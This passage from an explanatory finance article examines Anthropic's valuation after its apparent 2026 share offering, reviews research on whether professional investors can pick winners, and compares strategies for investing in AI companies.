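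If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need about $730 billion in revenue. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about 27% a year for a decade. That is far slower than its recent growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic put its net retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier had increased their spending ninefold. But that rate can't continue for long, since another year of it would take Anthropic's revenue above $600 billion.

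Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes says this total excludes expected computing payments, which would raise the figure to more than 15 years. The payments stretch over about two decades, according to Rijo. Equal annual payments on the $895 billion would be $45 billion, or about two thirds of current annual revenue, but Anthropic owes about $70 billion in the first year.

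If Anthropic's revenue reached $730 billion, the same commitments would equal little more than one year's revenue. Growth that justified the share price would also make the commitments affordable. If growth stopped, shareholders would lose much of their money while the company struggled to pay its suppliers.

The calculation leaves out new shares. If Anthropic's share count grew by 2% a year, perhaps to pay staff, there would be 22% more shares after ten years, and the profit needed would rise to about $220 billion. A higher purchase price has a similar effect. By December 4, the shares were about 24% above their first-day close, which alone would raise the profit needed to about $225 billion.

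Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, tried to value Anthropic's whole business before its offering. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), he used the outcome he considered most likely and invited readers to substitute their own. 金融界 reports that he valued the company at $1.48 trillion and expected its revenue to approach $1 trillion by 2036, with a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion.

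We can compare these three outcomes by assuming an operating margin of 27%, close to the one Damodaran used, a 21% tax rate and a price of 25 times earnings:

| Revenue in 2036 | Yearly profit after tax | Value of the company | Yearly return from $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $43 billion | $1.1 trillion | −5% |
| $1 trillion | $213 billion | $5.3 trillion | 12% |
| $1.5 trillion | $320 billion | $8.0 trillion | 16% |

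In the worst case, Anthropic would easily survive, with three times its current revenue and a large profit, but its shareholders would still have lost more than a third of their money. The table's valuations are also too high because they don't subtract the cash a company has to invest before it reaches these profits. This helps explain why Damodaran's own estimate is below $1.75 trillion.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Valuing dot-coms after the fall*, written after the 2000 crash, recommends assigning a probability to each outcome, including extremes such as bankruptcy. If the three outcomes in the table have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the weighted average value implies a return of about 11% a year. If the probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%, the return drops to about 8%. Both sets are plausible, so an investor who needs 10% a year could reasonably decide either way on buying the shares.

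McKinsey Quarterly also warns against assuming that a technology company will earn high returns because it needs few physical assets. The author's wife loved the eToys website but often bought the toys she found there elsewhere. When customers can easily switch suppliers, profits stay low however good the product is. Model developers face this problem too, which makes the 27% margin uncertain.

Professional estimates of Anthropic's value differ enormously. According to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026), the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's figure. The firm argued that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion price. The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou considers such precise estimates nearly worthless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), he argues that the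 assumptions matter far more than the mathematics, and he suspects nobody can say what the AI industry will look like in five years.

Valuation still helps investors work out what they have to believe to justify a price. A firm that may well fail can be a better purchase than one that will almost certainly survive. Suppose a start-up costs $10 billion and has an even chance of being worth $60 billion or nothing in ten years. Its average future value is $30 billion, a return of almost 12% a year. If Anthropic reached a yearly profit of $90 billion in ten years and traded at 25 times earnings, investors who bought at a valuation of $1.75 trillion would earn only about 2.5% a year, half of what ten-year Treasury bonds paid in December 2026.

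### Can professionals pick the winners?

Marks doubts that investors can beat the market with published figures about the present, because everyone has them and AI may process them better than people do. He thinks an advantage must come from understanding what the figures imply, or from judging things such as the quality of a company's managers. Few people are much better than others at this.

Some hedge funds seem to have had such an advantage during the dot-com boom. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) used regulatory filings to track the shares that about fifty hedge fund managers owned between 1998 and 2000. The managers held a larger proportion of their portfolios in technology shares than the market did, then reduced their holdings of particular companies before those shares fell. This suggests skill at choosing when to sell, since the same companies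 had been good investments a few months earlier. However, the filings didn't cover bets on falling prices, so they show only part of what the funds were doing.

Two hedge funds show how hard the timing was. Tiger Management, run by Julian Robertson, correctly judged that technology shares were too expensive and avoided them, but its clients withdrew money as the shares kept rising. It announced that it would close in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. George Soros's Quantum Fund bought technology shares late in the boom and lost heavily that spring.

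Mutual fund managers show less evidence of skill. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) studied American share funds from 1962 to 1993. Funds that did well one year tended to do well the next, but mostly because they already owned shares that were rising and some charged lower fees. The clearest lasting pattern was that the worst funds stayed bad. An investor would therefore have little reason to expect last year's best AI fund to keep doing well.

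Success lasts longer among venture capital firms. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that firms whose last fund had beaten its rivals tended to do so again. But investors in a new fund can't yet know how the previous one will turn out, because many of its start-ups are still private. When Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?*, used only the results available while a firm was raising money, past success still helped to predict the performance of venture funds, but no longer did so for buyout funds, which buy whole companies.

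The venture firms' lasting success may come partly from better opportunities. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that each additional public listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher among its later ones. But the early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, an ability the firms didn't keep. Their reputation seems to have brought them better start-ups afterward. Investors in listed AI shares can't gain this advantage, because anyone can buy those shares, whatever their reputation.

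These studies measure returns, so they don't show whether professionals can predict which firms will stay in business. Bessembinder told CNBC that the crucial question for investors is "Do I think I have the skill?" (Morrow, 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*). His work on the concentration of returns shows how large the reward for that skill would be, but doesn't show that many people have it.

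### When each strategy wins

Imagine a stock market in which ten AI firms of equal value make up half of the total, roughly the share that AI-related companies had in the S&P 500 in October 2026. Over five years, the other half of the market gains 30%. An investor with $100 can buy one AI firm, all ten or the whole market, or can wait to buy all ten after they have fallen by 70%. Leaving out interest on cash, the results are:

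| Strategy | One firm rises 20-fold, nine fail, with no fall of 70% on the way | One firm rises fourfold, nine fail, after a fall of 70% | A newcomer beats all ten, which lose 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one firm | $2,000 or nothing | $400 or nothing | $10 |
| Hold all ten | $200 | $40 | $10 |
| Hold the whole market | $165 | $85 | $70 |
| Wait for a fall of 70% | $100 | $133 | $33 |

Picking a winner pays best if the investor is skilled and the industry isn't too expensive. An investor with a 20% chance of choosing the winner, twice the ordinary chance, would average $400 in the first case, though four out of five such investors would lose everything. In the second case, the same investor would average only $80, so even people who are unusually good at picking winners can lose money on average if they pay too much for every candidate.

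When the possible prize is huge, small errors in estimating its probability can also be very expensive. Marks gives the example of Etched, a chip start-up that raised $120 million in 2024. If $120 million bought the whole company, and it could one day be worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of success would make the average return more than eight times the investment, while a 0.01% chance would make the average result a loss. Hardly anyone could tell those two chances apart, and Marks warns that the thought of a trillion dollars will override good sense.

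**Holding a basket** removes the need to choose among the ten, but the basket must include the winner. Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, points out in Marks's 2025 memo that early leaders in internet search and social media, such as Lycos and MySpace, lost to companies that appeared later. A basket of AI shares bought in 2026 could likewise miss winners that have yet to appear.

O'Leary also explains why a basket suits shareholders better than lenders. Suppose an investor puts $10 into each of ten firms. Three fail, six keep the same value and one rises to six times its value. The shares end up worth $120. If the investor had instead lent each firm $10 for a year at 10% interest and recovered half of the money lent to the three failures, the total would be $92. The winner's lenders get back only their principal and interest, however much the firm grows. Oaktree is mainly a lender,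 so O'Leary is arguing against its usual approach for this kind of competition.

**Holding the whole market** limits the loss if AI disappoints and gives any listed firm that succeeds a growing share of the portfolio. Only 41% of American stocks beat Treasury bills over the past century, but the market as a whole returned about 10% a year, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* (2026). Morningstar sells indexes, so it benefits when investors decide to hold the whole market, though its figures come from Bessembinder's independent research.

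An index investor still makes a large bet on AI. Seven technology companies accounted for 45% of the growth in the total value of American shares from 2022 to 2025, according to Damodaran's slides from NYU Stern. The whole market can also be too expensive. 华尔街见闻 reports that in October 2026 the American market traded at about 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, close to the 1999 record of 44. Ratios based on forecast earnings looked much less alarming. The five largest technology companies traded at about 23 times forecast earnings, compared with 65 times in 2000. The ten-year average includes years before AI profits took off, while the forecasts assume those profits will last.

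Investment firms disagree about which measure to trust, and both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (Dubach, 2026) compares a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and emphasizes their growing revenue, with AQR, a fund manager whose models predict modest returns from expensive American shares and better returns from other developed countries. Investors who moved their money to those countries would do better if American prices fell relative to earnings, but those who moved too early would have missed much of the AI boom.

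**Waiting to buy after a fall** works only if prices drop below today's level and the investor then has the courage to buy. The industries that crashed in the study by Greenwood and colleagues first rose by another 30% on average. If AI shares did the same and then fell by 40%, they would end up 22% below today's price. A fall of 20% would leave them 4% above it, and the investor would have gained only interest by waiting. In almost half of the study's cases, prices did not fall by 40% within two years.

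A lower price may not make a share cheaper relative to its earnings. If a share falls from $100 to $80 while its yearly earnings fall from $5 to $3.20, it goes from 20 to 25 times earnings. According to *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026), Marks gave a similar warning to people hurrying to buy AI shares.

After the sell-off of November 5, 2026, the television host Jim Cramer called Nvidia's shares a bargain at less than 12 times the next year's earnings, Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*. Anyone who bought that day had lost roughly a third of their money by November 20. Cramer had said the gains would take "pain first," and two weeks is too short to prove him wrong. But the shares are a bargain only if Nvidia earns as much as forecast.

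In the same article, the economic analyst Skanda Amarnath warns that AI spending tends to be either "on or off," so earnings could drop suddenly. Timna Tanners, an analyst at Wells Fargo, thinks companies can't easily change the spending already under way and expects the real test in 2028. An investor who wants to see whether Nvidia's profits hold up before buying may have to wait two years, and by then the share price will probably have moved.
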